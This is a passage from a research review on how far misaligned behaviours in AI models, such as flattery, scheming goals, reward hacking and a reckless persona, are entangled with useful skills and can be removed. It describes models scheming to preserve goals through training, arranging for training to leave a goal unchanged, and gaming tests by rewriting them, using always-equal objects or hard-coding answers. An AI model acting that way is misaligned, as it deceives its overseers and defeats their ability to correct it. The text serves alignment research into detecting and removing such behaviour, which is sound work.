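Suppose a method cuts a model's flattery from 60% of answers to 6%, while its mathematics score falls from 80 to 70. The method appears to have removed 90% of the flattery and lowered the mathematics score by ten points. Brief training on the model's own earlier answers then raises the mathematics score to 78 and flattery to 9%. Testers next try to revive the flattery in this repaired model, using unrelated training and prompts like those that first taught it to flatter, and flattery rises to 40%. The method has therefore removed only a third of the flattery,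 and the mathematics score has fallen by two points rather than ten.

The order matters because the repair could revive the behaviour or make it easier to revive. The original model should also go through the same steps. If the testers' prompts raised its flattery from 60% to 90%, the removal would have achieved more than the one-third figure suggests.

Researchers should judge entanglement from these later figures, provided that they fix the amount of training used in the recovery attempts. With unlimited training, a model could learn to flatter or do mathematics from scratch, so its recovery would not show what it had kept. A model that never had the behaviour gives a baseline, as the English-only model did for French. If this baseline model learns to flatter as quickly as the treated model from the same few examples, the return of flattery is no evidence that the treated model had kept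 the behaviour.

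## Whether a goal can be separated from the skills that serve it

Here, an agent has a goal if it steers towards some outcome in many situations and finds another route when blocked. A goal is therefore a kind of disposition, and "wanting" an outcome means steering towards it. A backdoor needs little more than a trigger and a phrase to output, but a goal has no effect without planning, knowledge of the world and a sense of what to notice. Training rewards all of these skills. Whether engineers could remove a bad goal and keep the skills depends on how the network combines the two.

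### A goal beside the planner, or spread through it

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a report on whether AI systems might deceive the people who train them, contrasts two ways a network could hold a goal, in the section *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness*. In the clean case, the network has a "goal slot" and a separate engine containing everything useful for reaching goals, such as knowledge and the ability to reason from ends to means. If training puts a different goal in the slot, the same engine pursues it, much as a satnav plans a route to any address. In the messy case, the behaviour comes from a tangle of habits, impulses and desires that switch on in particular circumstances, and it is hard to separate the goals from the skills.

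In his talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Evan Hubinger separated a model's goal from its skills by dividing the model into a world model, an optimisation procedure and an objective. He found this division useful for analysis but didn't necessarily expect real models to be structured that way.

Carlsmith suspects that humans are somewhere between explicit planning and habit. People can work out how to do a task they have never seen before, but they also take a cookie because they walked past the jar. A bond trader with good instincts will often beat one who reasons through every trade, although the same instincts might fail in cryptocurrency. Training on very varied tasks should favour planning, while training for speed on a narrow range of tasks should favour habits. Advanced AI models will probably have some of both.

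In one of Carlsmith's examples, Bob and Fred, who are equally able, apply for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and plans to give his wages to animal charities, while Fred enjoys the work. Fred will probably do the job better, because Bob's compassion distracts him and makes him slower to push animals into cages. Bob's compassion is one of his values, but it also affects how well he works, so training him to work faster could weaken it.

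Carlsmith admits that the distinction is hazy and asks for theoretical work to sharpen it. One way to sharpen it is to measure how much capability a model loses when a goal is removed. A goal is then clean to the extent that someone could swap it for another without making the model worse at pursuing whatever goal it has.

### Whether playing along keeps a goal fixed

Carlsmith uses "scheming" to mean performing well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. To scheme, a model would have to understand that it is in training and have a goal that extends beyond its current task. In 2023, Carlsmith estimated about a 25% chance that a model would scheme if developers trained it by the standard methods and it was somewhat more capable than humans, had goals and understood its situation.

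A model might scheme to protect its goal from training. If it openly pursued an unwanted goal, it would lose reward, and training would change the goal. By playing along, it might keep the goal until it could act on it. This works only if playing along preserves the goal. The strictest version of that assumption is the crystallization hypothesis, which holds that the goal stops changing once the model is playing along. Carlsmith sets out the reasoning in *Aiming at reward-on-the-episode as part of a power-motivated instrumental strategy*. A model that plays along is already aiming at high reward, if only as a means to something else. Changing its goal could only make it aim at reward less well, so training can improve only the skills it uses to get reward.

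Carlsmith tests this with a thought experiment. A trillionaire offers to pay an altruist with no interest in bricks billions of dollars to stack them in the desert for a million years, attached to a machine that adjusts every neuron. The machine makes whatever the brain just did more likely when the stacking goes better than expected, and less likely when it goes worse. If the crystallization hypothesis holds for people, the altruist can safely accept, because stacking as well as possible would leave the machine nothing to improve except skill, and the money would still go to good causes at the end.

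Carlsmith doubts that a goal can be separated from the skills that serve it. After a million years, the altruist might well love fine brickwork and feel disgust at a crooked row. These feelings would help with the stacking, and the machine strengthens whatever helps. Because it cannot distinguish skills from values, it could leave the values unchanged only if the brain happened to store them separately.

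The story concerns a human brain, so it can't establish what happens in a neural network. But fine-tuning language models on harmless tasks has a similar side effect, unintentionally weakening their tendency to refuse harmful requests. The strict hypothesis therefore requires both that the goal be separable from the skills that serve it and that training leave the goal unchanged.

A looser hypothesis allows the goal to change somewhat, provided that the model would still want its later self to succeed. An animal lover might leave the factory farm hardened to the suffering there but still give the wages to charity. But an altruist who came out of the desert caring only about bricks would have gained nothing. Carlsmith expects larger changes when training pushes hard for maximum reward, because it may keep changing the goal until it finds the version that earns the most. Scheming also takes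 extra work, such as thinking about the training process and checking whether it is time to defect, so strong enough pressure might replace the schemer with a model that does the task for its own sake.

### A goal that earns nothing may drift

The researcher Katja Grace raised a different objection, which applies even to a perfectly clean goal. A model that plays along in training because it wants to escape later and make paperclips would behave the same way if it wanted to make staples instead. Both goals earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't stop training from turning one into the other, and the goal's content may "float around".

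Hubinger's talk starts from the same fact and reaches the opposite conclusion. A model that plays along performs equally well whether it cares about gold coins, stamps or paperclips, so training no longer has a reason to alter what it cares about. If R is the reward and c stands for the content of the goal, both arguments assume that

∂R/∂c = 0

for every goal that gives the model a reason to play along. A ball on a level table is in the same position. It stays where it is if nobody touches the table, but if somebody knocks it, it doesn't roll back. Whether the goal crystallizes or drifts therefore depends on how much else is pushing it.

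Hubinger mentions one such push, regularization, which is pressure on the weights unrelated to the task. A common form, weight decay, shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. If the fraction is one in a million, a weight that no reward reinforces loses about 1% of its size in 10,000 steps and 63% in a million. Weight decay would hardly affect the goal during a short round of fine-tuning, but it could during a long training run. It would probably weaken the goal rather than change it from paperclips to staples. If the goal became so weak that the model stopped doing what training rewards, its reward would drop and training would push it to perform well again, though perhaps from a different motive.

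A model that foresaw the drift might not scheme, since it would gain nothing by helping a successor whose goal was staples. But the staple version would reason the same way and not scheme either. It would then get less reward, so training wouldn't favor it, and the paperclip version wouldn't be replaced after all. Carlsmith doesn't try to resolve this circularity, but guesses that a model that knew its goal would drift this way wouldn't scheme.

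Two experiments bear on how fast unrewarded content changes, although neither involves scheming. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained small networks to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, then trained copies of them to reach a different object. Each stage lasted 3 million steps. In the 96 two-stage runs considered here, the maze held only the current goal, so a preference for an absent colour or shape was neither rewarded nor penalised. Brown and Young later put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. They found that after the second stage, agents still valued features of their first goal, even features that the second goal didn't share.

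Wording seems to be less stable. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) studied models that reason in writing and earn reward only for a correct final answer. They proved that this training doesn't limit how far the language of the reasoning can drift from human language, whereas imitating example texts does. In their experiments, training runs with the same starting model and data developed different ways of writing. The language drifted when a task was new to the model, but not when training could draw out an ability the model already had.

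The two results may differ because the objects the maze agents had learned to value were absent during the second stage, whereas a reasoning model uses its written language on every problem. Training changes the parts of a model that are in use more than the idle parts, as Feng and colleagues argued about specialised features. A schemer's goal would be in use, because the model would consult it whenever it worked out that playing along was worthwhile. The goal therefore seems more like the reasoning model's wording than the maze agents' liking for an absent object. The analogy is loose, though, because wording can affect whether an answer is right, while it is supposed to make no difference whether the schemer's goal is paperclips or staples.

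A goal could also disappear because training rebuilds the rest of the agent. According to *Superintelligence's goals are likely to be random*, an essay that takes up the zero-slope argument, training may combine the most useful parts of an agent into a better one whose goals sit in other parameters. The old goal would then have no influence, even if its parameters had never changed. The essay's evidence comes from small networks that memorize answers to arithmetic problems while slowly building a general method in the same weights. They switch to the method once it is accurate enough. By the essay's own account, nobody knows how common this is. If it is common in large models, goals are least likely to crystallize while capabilities are growing fastest.

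### A coding agent that wants its tests to pass

The same questions arise for a more ordinary agent, such as a model trained to write programs and rewarded with a point whenever a program passes a set of automatic tests. Suppose some of the tests have loopholes, and the model develops the goal of passing the tests by any means. Of 100 training tasks, it solves 70 properly and passes another 12 by exploiting loopholes, so it earns 82 points. It solves 10 of the 70 only because it learns what the program should do by reading the tests closely, which is also how it finds the loopholes.

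The table shows what would happen to these invented scores if someone changed one part of the agent and left the rest alone.

| Change to the agent | Training reward | Programs that work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82 | 70 |
| Halve its success at planning | 41 | 35 |
| Remove the habit of reading tests closely | 60 | 60 |
| Replace the wish for a pass with a wish to do what the user asked | 70 | 70 |
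| Replace an aim beyond the task with another that also favours doing well | 82 | 70 |

Planning serves every goal the agent might have, so damaging it lowers reward everywhere, and training strongly preserves it. The reading habit is harder to classify because it is part of the cheating but also helps with honest work. A developer who removed it to stop the cheating would lose ten working programs.

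Replacing the model's wish to pass the tests would lower its reward by 12 points without losing any working programs. The wish is therefore entangled with the reward but not with the skill that the developer values. Researchers can easily miss this distinction because they often use reward to measure capability. A developer could remove the wish without harming that skill, but further training on the same tests would tend to bring the wish back.

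Closing the loopholes would stop cheating from earning reward, but it might not remove the agent's wish to pass tests. If every test now demands a working program, an agent that wants to pass and one that wants to satisfy the user behave identically, and the reward no longer favours either. The old wish might last until the agent met another flawed test. Brown and Young found that when the first and second goals in their mazes shared a feature, such as a colour, agents came to value the new feature much less than when the goals shared nothing. By analogy, if the wish to pass tests continues to earn reward, it may hinder the agent from learning to care about what the user asked for.

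The table assumes that the wish to pass the tests is separate from the agent's working habits. In another agent, that wish might partly consist of habits such as reading the tests closely, stopping as soon as they pass, and paying little attention to instructions that no test covers. Replacing the wish would then mean changing those habits too, and the agent would lose some of the ten programs as a result.

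The agent might also have an aim beyond the task, such as getting itself copied onto more computers. If that aim plays no part in its work, deleting it doesn't lower the reward. If the agent passes tests only because it expects success to lead to more copies, it is scheming. The aim's entanglement then depends on how much reward is lost under the least damaging way of removing it, which here is to replace it with another aim. Deleting it without a replacement might leave the agent with no reason to finish a program, and the resulting collapse in reward could make the aim look more entangled than it is. Any aim that gave the agent a reason to write good programs, including doing what the user asked, would keep the score at 82, provided the agent still used loopholes to pass tests as readily as before.

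### Why easy replacement and long survival can go together

Removing a messy goal damages skills, but training those skills also changes the goal, just as the machine changes what the brick-stacker loves. The entangled disposition in the two-parameter example shifted in the same way. A messy misaligned goal should therefore be hard for engineers to remove, but further training should gradually turn it into a different goal, which may be better or worse.

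Both predictions reverse if the goal is clean, meaning that it is stored separately from the skills that serve it. An engineer with the right tools who knew where the goal was stored could replace it in an afternoon, but ordinary capability training would be unlikely to change it. Training aimed at bad behaviour might not change it either, because a scheming model behaves well in training and so is not penalised. The planted backdoor probably survived safety training for a similar reason. A clean goal could therefore last through years of development.

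Scheming may also need a fairly clean goal. Carlsmith points out that a helpful assistant could earn most of its reward through good habits, without calculating anything about the future. A schemer, however, has to behave well because it calculates that doing so will bring power later, and it must be ready to stop when the time comes. If so, entanglement probably gives the most dangerous goals little protection from deliberate removal, and routine training is also unlikely to disturb them much. Carlsmith offers this as a tentative intuition, and a schemer could still be partly messy, as a spy can be.

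A model might in principle protect its goal from training by arranging for its performance to suffer if the goal changed. Training would then avoid changing the goal because that would lower the reward. Carlsmith thinks this would be hard for any model that isn't vastly superhuman. The model would need to know its own goals, commit itself reliably, and make its performance respond even to tiny changes in the goal, because training works by tiny changes. Training might also remove the arrangement. An engineer could likewise remove it first and then replace the goal. The protection would be strong only if the arrangement itself depended on skills the model couldn't do without.

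### Whether a goal has a place in the network

All of this assumes that a network has a particular goal for engineers to find. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that it may not. In their example, a mouse in a maze might want that piece of cheese or any cheese, cheese now or cheese later, or just an end to its hunger, and its behaviour might fit every description. Different networks could also pursue the same goal through different mechanisms. Part of a goal may also lie outside the agent. For example, a mouse that has learned to look for something yellow is seeking cheese only because the yellow things around it are cheese.

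The coding agent has the same problem. It might want its tests to pass, or a message reporting that they passed, or whatever its grader approves of. If these always coincide in training, there may be no fact about which one the agent wants. Grace's objection depends on the model having a definite goal that is free to change, but Rajcic and Søgaard's argument suggests that the goal's content may be undecided until the agent meets a situation where the three no longer coincide.

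Rajcic and Søgaard's experiment is less persuasive than their examples. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from the raw weights which task a network had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, though they accept that the classifiers may have been the wrong kind. The result casts doubt only on this way of looking for goals, because a network's weights determine everything it does. If two networks behave differently, the difference must be somewhere in the weights, even if a simple classifier can't detect it.

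Studying a model's activity has given better results than studying its raw weights, at least for short-term goals. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, gave a Qwen coding model with 32 billion parameters lists of two to four small jobs, such as checking a list of words for palindromes. They found 122 attention heads whose combined output indicated which job the model would do next. Three tokens before the model began the relevant code, a description generated from that output matched the coming job more than 90% of the time. When they copied the output into a run in another programming language, the model carried out the same job in that language in up to 96% of cases. The choice of job was evidently separable from the skill of coding it in Python or C++.

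But when the researchers stopped those 122 heads from reading the task, the model still did the next job almost as well, apparently by using other heads. Performance fell sharply only when they blocked 250. The model seemed to keep rereading the list in the prompt and comparing it with the code written so far, rather than forming the goal once and carrying it forward. When the researchers changed what the 250 heads read from the list, the model switched to a different job about 94% of the time. In this experiment, the goal was partly outside the network, in the user's instructions, much as Rajcic and Søgaard would expect.

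An engineer can sometimes measure how hard a goal is to remove without finding it, by comparing the model's behavior before and after a change. If the goal is undecided, though, the result will depend on which situations the engineer tests. The coding agent might stop exploiting loopholes in tests but still mislead a human reviewer, and the engineer would have to check both to know that part of the old disposition remained. Finding the goal matters more for replacing it, which should be easy if goals are separable from skills. Sen Sharma and colleagues could redirect the model easily because they knew which text specified the job. An unwanted aim that training had put into the weights would have no such text, so replacing it would be a much harder test of whether goals are separable from skills.

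## Misbehaviour learned together with a useful skill

The imaginary coding agent learned to cheat from the same rewards that taught it to program. Most of the real behaviours described so far, such as refusal and the planted backdoors, came from separate training. Misbehaviour might be harder to remove if the model learned it together with a useful skill, because training could have made both depend on the same parts of the model.

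### Using a skill in a different style

An experiment published in May 2026 tested this idea with harmless habits. Models learned two tasks at once, each in its own style, such as bold text for one and plain text for the other. The researchers then asked for each task in the other task's style. If accuracy fell, the skill depended partly on the style in which the model had learned it.

They chose three tasks that the models could do badly or not at all before training:

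- **Chess puzzles.** The model saw a position and the opponent's move, and had to find the best continuation.
- **Table lookup.** One table matched Greek letters to numbers, and another matched numbers to colours. Given two letters, the model had to find their numbers, subtract the smaller from the larger, and name the colour for the result. The instructions never mentioned subtraction, so the model had to learn that step from examples, and the tables changed every time.
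- **Recent facts.** The model answered 1,429 questions about events in 2024. All of them were too recent for Llama-3.1-8B to know, and about half were too recent for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

The pairs of styles were bold or plain text, a hedging or a confident tone, and answers with or without step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning may well affect whether an answer is right, but bold text does not.

The researchers measured the effect of a swap by the performance gap. It is 0 if the model does equally well in both styles and 1 if it can't do the task at all in the untrained style, which corresponds to

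gap = (accuracy in trained style − accuracy in other style) / accuracy in trained style

A model that solves 60% of problems in its trained style and 45% in the other has a gap of 0.25.

Changing the tone or formatting made almost no difference on table lookup and recent facts, but reasoning mattered more. When gpt-oss-120b learned facts with step-by-step reasoning, the gap grew steadily during training. The model struggled to answer directly, although the questions don't require reasoning, apparently because it had come to rely on writing out the steps.

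Chess gave the most surprising result. The gap between the trained and untrained styles was substantial even for formatting and tone, which have nothing to do with finding a good move. For about 5,000 training steps the model got better at chess in both styles, though more slowly in the untrained one, and then its accuracy in the untrained style began to fall. This may mean that harder skills become more closely tied to the style a model learns them in. But chess differed from the other tasks in several ways, including the length of the answers, so difficulty may not be the cause.

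The models also tended to ignore the request to change style, which can hide a gap. Suppose a model keeps its old style in half of its answers and gets 60% of those right, but gets only 30% right when it does switch. Its overall accuracy is 45%, so the measured gap is 0.25, while the gap among answers that really changed style is 0.5. In general, if a share *a* of the answers follow the new style and the rest are as accurate as before,

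measured gap = a × true gap

The researchers discarded results once *a* fell below 50%, so by this reasoning the true gap could be up to twice the measured one. Doubling a gap near zero changes little, so the finding for easy tasks still holds. But on chess, the cut-off left only about 1,000 steps of results for bold and plain text and almost none for reasoning.

All the training was supervised fine-tuning on fairly artificial tasks, whereas developers mostly use reinforcement learning to build advanced skills. The researchers doubted that the chess result would carry over. Inoculation prompting, which asks for a bad behaviour during training and drops the request afterwards, depends on the same kind of skill transfer and has worked well on realistic coding tasks. A gap is also only an upper limit on entanglement, since a little practice in the new style might close it.

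### Learning a narrow lesson without the broad one

In emergent misalignment, a model learns one narrow bad habit and starts to misbehave on unrelated subjects. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes the original demonstration, in which fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code led a model to praise dictators and recommend crimes. The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a broader set of 48. The broad misbehaviour largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, so the code alone can't have caused it.

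One explanation is that the model keeps track of what kind of author is writing. Insecure code offered without a warning suggests a careless or malicious author, and the model then writes as that author on every subject. Another is that training changes whatever parameters help with the narrow task, and some of those parameters also affect other behaviour. Both explanations imply that the narrow habit and the broad misbehaviour share internal mechanisms, though the two might still be separable.

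Orgad and colleagues tested this with their pruning method on the same three Llama and Qwen models as in their main experiments. They used three kinds of bad advice, on medicine, extreme sports and risky investments. For each kind, they used a fine-tuned model's answers to find the weights that supported the bad advice. They deleted these weights, at most one in 10,000, from the original model before fine-tuning it on bad advice.

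Pruning substantially reduced broad misalignment in every model and for every kind of advice. For example, after training on bad medical advice, an unpruned Qwen model told a user who was fed up with her husband to steal from him, while the pruned one suggested couples therapy. Deleting random weights of similar size had no such effect, and deleting the weights for harmful answers helped only occasionally. Pruning weights chosen using one kind of advice often reduced the misalignment caused by another kind.

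The pruned models still learned to give the bad advice itself. A separate model rated how strongly each answer showed the trained habit, from 0 to 10. Models scored at most 0.54 before fine-tuning and high afterwards, with very little difference between pruned and unpruned models. Orgad and colleagues ran this test on the same examples they had used to choose which weights to prune, where pruning should have interfered most.

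This is good evidence that a broad disposition can be separated from the narrow lesson that normally produces it. Most of the models' other abilities also survived, although one Qwen model became significantly worse at coding after pruning based on the sports advice. But the narrow lesson was a bad habit, not a skill that a developer would want to keep. The researchers also deleted the weights before the misbehaviour existed, so the results don't show how much capability a model would lose if the misbehaviour were removed afterwards. Longer fine-tuning might still produce the misbehaviour without the missing weights, as it did despite the blocked features in *BLOCK-EM*.

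### Preventing and removing a bad persona

Nadaf's experiments on Qwen2.5-14B, one of the models that Orgad and colleagues had pruned, suggest that the broad misbehaviour is easier to prevent than to remove. Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf gave the model the same answers twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as cautious. Any difference in the model's activity on those answers therefore had to come from the description of the speaker.

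For each of four subjects, Nadaf kept the four directions of activity, out of a possible 5,120, that best captured this difference. The overlap between different subjects' directions averaged 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0008 for random directions. The model therefore seems to have a general representation of a reckless speaker that it uses on many subjects.

Nadaf removed these directions from the model's activity with the same kind of projection that Ronchetti used on weight changes. The table shows the effects of removing them at different times and of adding them to a model that had never learned to give bad advice.

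| Intervention | Effect on broad misalignment | Same intervention with random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Remove them throughout fine-tuning | fell from 27.7% to 0% | 27.5% |
| Remove them after fine-tuning, as the model answers | fell by about a third | no reduction |
| Add them to the original model | rose from 0% to as much as 45.4% | no misalignment |

The directions can evidently produce the misbehaviour, and the model needed them to learn it during training. Once the model had learned it, they accounted for only about a third of it. Other mechanisms may have produced the rest, or the later intervention may have been weaker.

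Three attempts to edit the misbehaviour out of the weights after fine-tuning also failed. In one, Nadaf cleared the persona directions from the weights, but adding the same small amount of the persona to the model's activity brought the misbehaviour back. About 97% of the persona's representation had formed again inside the space the edit was supposed to clear. All three edits used the same method to translate directions of activity into weight changes, and it matched the changes from fine-tuning poorly. In one edit, the part removed was only 0.3% of what fine-tuning had changed. The failures are therefore better evidence about the method than about how entangled the misbehaviour was.

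Removing the directions during fine-tuning also stopped the model from learning the narrow habit. Its score for giving bad advice fell from 0.90 to 0. This seems to contradict Orgad and colleagues, but Nadaf judged the narrow habit and the broad misbehaviour on the same alignment scale, so anything that made all answers more aligned would lower both. Orgad and colleagues scored the narrow habit separately, which makes their result more reliable on this point. The two interventions also differ. A model that can't represent a reckless speaker may be unable to give reckless advice on any subject, whereas deleting a few weights may only stop the habit from spreading.

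In a related experiment, Nadaf prevented fine-tuning from changing the weight directions that misaligned models have in common. This slightly reduced the model's preference for misaligned answers. It also cut the model's score for portraying a bad character on request from 9.3 to 3.5, while the same restriction on random directions left that score at 9.6. Ordinary benchmarks, such as mathematics tests, would miss the loss of this skill, which a novelist might want when writing a villain.

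Nadaf also tried to forecast the misbehaviour from the first step of fine-tuning. This kind of early measurement might predict which behaviours survive later training. The effect of that step on each test question correlated at about 0.8 with the change after further training, but mostly because the answers to some questions shifted more easily than others under any training. A first step on harmless chat pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than a first step on insecure code did, so the measure could not have identified the dangerous dataset.

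### Learning to cheat while learning to code

Reward hacking is closer to what worries developers, because a model can learn it from the same tasks that teach it useful skills. The score used in training is a proxy for what developers want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines reward hacking as a shift during training towards outputs that maximise the proxy but do worse on the true objective. For example, in the coding tasks of *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), models learned to rewrite the tests instead of solving the problem, without being prompted to do so.

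MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, found that this kind of cheating can spread to other behaviour. They told a model about possible hacks, either in the prompt or by fine-tuning it on synthetic documents. One hack returned an object that counts as equal to everything, so every check of the answer succeeded. The model then learned to use the hacks through reinforcement learning in coding environments from Anthropic's own training, and it went on to misbehave in unrelated tests, including through deception and sabotage of research.

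Learning to cheat does not always lead to broad misbehaviour, however. In March 2026, another group repeated the experiment with four open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. When the prompt described the hacks, all four learned to cheat under most settings, but broad misbehaviour was inconsistent. With synthetic documents, one of the most misaligned models framed a colleague in 65% of trials on one test but misbehaved in no more than 5.5% of cases on three others. When the group combined the documents with the prompt, the largest model learned to cheat but misbehaved significantly less than before.

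If cheating and broader misbehaviour always relied on the same mechanism, models that learned one should have acquired the other. The group suggested that a model might memorise the hacks when only three are available, while a greater variety might force it to learn a general strategy of looking for exploits. Memorised tricks could stay separate from everything else the model has learned, but a general strategy would need planning and an understanding of how graders work, so it would share more machinery with useful skills and perhaps with other kinds of misbehaviour.

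Some of the misbehaviour that seems to come from learning to cheat may instead come from fine-tuning on the documents about cheating. In two of the four models, misbehaviour rose after this fine-tuning and before any reinforcement learning, whereas MacDiarmid and colleagues had found no such rise.

Models can also practise coding without learning to cheat. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) compared two kinds of reinforcement learning in two models that had learned different rules for their character. After training that rewarded hacks, the models cheated on 52% and 13% of the tasks in one test. After ordinary practice on coding tasks that nobody had deliberately made hackable, they cheated on 0.5% and 6.4%. Rewarding hacks raised the models' scores on one set of honest coding tasks but lowered them on another.

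### Why stronger models appear to hack less

If hacking depended on general ability, one might expect stronger models to hack more. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, found the opposite. They gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a reader for a simple data format to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, but not a second set of tests that used the same features in combination. The hacking gap is

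hacking gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Models that scored higher on a general-knowledge exam had smaller gaps. But all the models passed nearly all the visible tests, so the gap was close to the share of hidden tests that a model failed. A stronger model will therefore have a smaller gap simply because it writes better programs. For example, if two models pass 98% of the visible tests, but one passes 80% of the hidden tests and the other passes 50%, their gaps are 18 and 48 points, even if neither tries to cheat.

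Most of the failures looked like lack of skill, and deliberate exploits were rare. In one database task, an agent wrote code for each feature separately and passed every visible test, but the features didn't work together and it passed only 35% of the hidden tests. The gap between visible and hidden test results also tended to grow with the size of the program, as one would expect if it partly measured difficulty.

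Adding harder visible tests helped distinguish poor incentives from lack of skill. When the researchers let agents see tests that combined features, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9. The agents evidently had the skill to do better but no reason to use it. The gap barely changed on several other tasks, and it grew by 25 points on a compiler task, probably because those programs were hard to get right.

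Comparing different models wouldn't show how entangled hacking is with coding skill, even if hacking were measured perfectly. Suppose three models score 50, 65 and 80 on honest coding tasks and hack on 30%, 20% and 10% of the others. Removing the hacking might lower each model's coding score by eight points, or not at all. The correlation between skill and hacking would be the same either way, because it is calculated from the unaltered models. Measuring this drop requires comparing each model with a version of itself altered to remove the hacking. Stronger models may also hack less because their developers put more effort into preventing it.

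One run on the compiler task is more informative about separability. The agent first wrote a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later wrote a 2,900-line table of stored answers, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search procedure around the agent kept the table because its visible score was higher. The agent could evidently write a real compiler without cheating, even though cheating scored better. The cheating was therefore entangled with the reward rather than the skill, as with the imaginary coding agent.

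### Removing reward hacking and measuring the skill that remains

A few experiments from 2026 reduced reward hacking and also measured how well the model still did the task. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters first learned some hacks from examples. Reinforcement learning that penalised hacking then suppressed it, while success at the real task recovered and kept improving. Changing the prompt during training also reduced hacking, but the stricter of two versions lowered success at the real task to zero.

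A penalty works only on cheating the developers can detect. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) used a similar setting, in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model also writes the test that checks its answer, so it can cheat by changing the test. When the researchers penalised the only kind of cheating their monitor could detect, the model switched to another kind and used it in about 26% of its attempts.

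They then tried to keep the cheating separate as the model learned, using a version of the method that Shilov and colleagues had used on dangerous knowledge. They added two sets of new weights to a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters, one permanent and one disposable. Training on attempts that the monitor flagged as cheating changed only the disposable set, while training on other attempts changed both. The model also practised different programming problems with only the permanent set switched on. Before they discarded the disposable set, the model cheated in up to 38% of attempts. Afterwards it almost never cheated, and on a version of the task where cheating was impossible, its success rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before the training.

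As a control, they let every attempt change both sets of weights. When they discarded the same set from this model, it performed as well on the honest task but still cheated in about 22% of attempts. Cheating had evidently not separated from the skill by itself. But this doesn't show that the two were entangled, because the permanent weights may also have learned to cheat in a way that another method could have removed with little loss of skill.

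Useful learning can also end up in the disposable weights and be lost when they are discarded. Ward and colleagues note that their method often left a model worse at the task than a reward penalty did. The experiment shows that developers can make cheating separable from a skill, though sometimes with some loss of the skill. It does not show how separable cheating is after ordinary training.

Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, worked with a released model, Qwen3.5-27B, and made no attempt to separate anything during training. They gave it programming problems with faulty tests that only a cheat could pass, and measured its skill on the original versions of the same problems. From examples of the model cheating and declining to cheat, they found a direction of activity, v, associated with hacking. One method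 limits the activity h along this direction to a threshold τ while the model reasons:

h − max(0, vᵀh − τ)v

Activity below the threshold doesn't change, so most of the model's reasoning stays the same. Limiting the activity this way cut hacking from 27% to 3% or less without significantly changing the model's skill. A different intervention, which added a specially trained direction to the activity at every step, worked best. It cut hacking to zero and raised the share of original problems solved from 75% to 82%.

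These interventions don't change the weights, so they suppress the hacking without removing it. Even so, the model didn't need to hack to program well. Just telling it not to cheat reduced hacking to 2%, which suggests that the choice to cheat was easy to change, at least in this model. The direction also affected behaviour outside programming. When Meek and colleagues steered the model along it while it wrote short stories, the characters lied more often, and steering the opposite way made them lie somewhat less. Hacking may therefore share more mechanisms with dishonesty than with programming skill.

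Reward hacking can also survive later training on other material. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), models that had learned to hack still did so after training on synthetic documents about which coding style various authorities preferred. This fits the evidence from backdoors, since nothing in the documents discouraged cheating.

A more direct test of entanglement would start with a model that had learned to hack and to program in the same round of reinforcement learning, with no attempt to keep the two apart. Researchers would remove the hacking from its weights, measure how much honest programming skill it lost, and check whether the hacking came back. None of these experiments did all of that, so there is better evidence that hacking can be suppressed with little loss of skill than there is about how much skill is lost when it is removed.

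## Raising or lowering entanglement on purpose

If entanglement makes a behaviour hard to remove, developers should be able to make removal harder or easier by changing how much the behaviour shares with useful skills. Most attempts have tried to lower entanglement, so that engineers can delete dangerous knowledge or teach a skill without the bad habit that comes with it. Researchers who wanted to catch people copying their image classifiers made a well-known attempt to raise it.

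### Storing knowledge where engineers can delete it

Shilov and colleagues designed selective gradient masking so that engineers could delete the block of weights reserved for one subject. Wybitul and colleagues later used the method to vary entanglement.

Shilov and colleagues calculated the penalty from how much computing an ordinary model would need to do equally well. If it would need only 62% as much, the penalty is 38%. The table compares masking with leaving articles out of the training data, for a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia.

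| Method | Penalty on biology | Penalty on neighbouring subjects | Penalty on general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking, then deleting the block | 99% | 38% | 5% |
| Leaving out biology | 95–96% | 7% | −10% |
| Leaving out biology, medicine, chemistry and the environment | 95–96% | 67% | −15% |

The figures are negative because the filtered models were trained on more articles about other subjects, using the compute saved by filtering. Masking removed the most biology knowledge, but it also removed far more knowledge of medicine and chemistry than leaving out the biology articles did.

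The masked model was slow to relearn the deleted knowledge. Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned each model on equal parts biology and other text until it predicted biology text as well as an ordinary model. This took 350 steps for both the masked model and a model trained without biology or its neighbouring subjects, but only 50 for a model that had unlearned biology by representation misdirection. Masking had apparently removed most of the knowledge rather than suppressed it, although the masked model improved faster in the early steps than a comparable model trained without the biology articles.

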